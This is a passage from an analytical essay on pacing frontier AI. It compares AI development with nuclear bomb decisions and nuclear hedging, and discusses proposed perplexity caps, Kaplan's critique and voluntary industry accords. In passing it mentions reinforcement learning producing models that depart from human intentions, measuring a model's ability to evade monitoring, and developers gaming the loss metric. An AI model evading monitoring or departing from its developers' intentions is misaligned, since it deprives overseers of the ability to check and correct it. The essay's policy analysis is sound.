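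Altman and Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman don't give a figure for it, say who would check compliance, or specify a penalty for violations.

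Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the equivalent curve for Anthropic and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but he thinks perplexity has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most basic is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for good results.

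OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their scores on a general capability index as 127 and 149. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's reply, adds that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit on perplexity would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that perplexity hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A cap near GPT-4's level would have prevented little of what OpenAI achieved in that time.

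Kaplan also thinks developers could cheat by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays about as strong. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produced the letter Z would give some tokens a probability of zero. Since −ln 0 is infinite, its perplexity would be infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick, but there are probably subtler ones, and developers could disagree in good faith about what counts as cheating.

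Kaplan also worries that a cap on pretraining would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has found evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Alongside loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are more directly related to the danger than perplexity is, but METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that the research speedup will be hard for outsiders to verify.

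They disagree less than it may seem. Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining and is hard to compare between companies, and he proposed using it with other measurements. Larsen and colleagues share several of Kaplan's concerns but still support a cap, because they think it would slow development and developers could improve the rules later.

They also point out that companies under a cap would keep discovering better training methods without being free to use them fully. This unused progress would build up, and a company that broke the rules or waited for them to relax could then advance very quickly. In Gan's model of a pause, stockpiled chips create a similar problem. A company with unused methods would have a capability that it was deliberately not using, much as a hedging state does. This capability would be less secure than a store of plutonium,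 though, because a rival could steal a copy of the methods.

### What each body of research would predict

Studies of bomb decisions and studies of hedging lead to different expectations about how a dangerous capability arrives. The table shows a simplified version of each. Some scholars of bomb decisions, such as Koch, describe a series of decisions instead of a single one.

| Question | If AI resembles a bomb decision | If AI resembles hedging |
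|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | A national leader or a small group around one | Ministries, agencies and companies, while leaders postpone the main question |
| How often? | Once, or at a few moments that historians can date | Many times, in modest steps |
| With what justification? | A foreign threat or national prestige | Civilian or defensive benefits |
| In what secrecy? | The program is hidden | The capacity is visible and its purpose unclear |
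| With what end point? | A working weapon | A halt short of one, for as long as it suits the state |

Company executives made many of the important decisions about AI in 2025 and 2026. OpenAI halted its training in September without needing a minister's approval, within hours of disclosing that it was reviewing the incidents on government websites. The White House mostly left such choices to the companies. On 29 September, six of them signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

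This fits neither prediction very well. A few people can start or stop a large project on their own authority, as in studies of nuclear weapons decisions, but they don't govern a country. OpenAI wrote in an earlier statement, *governance of superintelligence*, that people around the world should democratically decide the limits on AI systems, but admitted that it did not know how to arrange this. Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The meeting covered in the article also produced support for building data centers faster.

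The frequency of decisions favors hedging more clearly. Brookings cites capital spending by five American companies on many separate projects, most of which the companies can justify by customer demand. OpenAI's perplexity data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, each an improvement or variation that the company could defend without deciding whether to build superintelligence. The sharp acceleration began around February 2026, but outsiders saw the data only in November. The data can't show whether the acceleration followed a deliberate decision by OpenAI's leaders or a series of technical successes.

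Governments have also made single decisions with clear dates. In November 2025, Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission and directing the Department of Energy to build an AI platform for scientific research. In the order, he compared the effort's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The single order and the comparison to a bomb program make this the best recent example for the bomb-decision view. However, the mission's stated purpose is scientific discovery, and the government has not taken over the development of frontier models.

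The bomb-decision view also fits export controls well. The June 2026 directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was a government order with immediate effects. But it concerned who could use existing models, so it resembles a nuclear supplier's decision more than a decision by a state seeking the bomb.

The justifications for building AI mix both kinds of reason. OpenAI considers it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and gives commercial, national and human reasons, including treatments for disease and defense against cyberattacks. Swedish ministers defended reactors in similarly practical terms, but they avoided saying that they wanted a bomb, whereas OpenAI writes openly about superintelligence. Trump refuses to slow down because, he says, the United States leads China and should stay ahead. Studies of decisions to build the bomb emphasize this sort of rivalry.

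Both bodies of research assume that states keep secrets mainly from foreign governments. But AI companies hide a good deal from each other. Anthropic said its redactions of METR's report removed information that could speed up other developers, and Pachocki hesitated to publish OpenAI's scores because competitors would learn where the company stood. A company that withholds a result for this reason may not be trying to hide its purpose, but a foreign government that sees only the redactions can't be sure of that.

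The hedging prediction does worst on the end point. OpenAI said in September that it would resume training once it had additional safeguards and expected to pause again as new problems arose. By 22 November it was publishing results for GPT-6.2 and for a stronger model that it had not released. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future, but developers could eventually pass each limit the two propose. A bomb program has a first weapon as its goal, while AI developers have not agreed on what would count as finishing. An improvement that meets one goal usually becomes the starting point for the next model.
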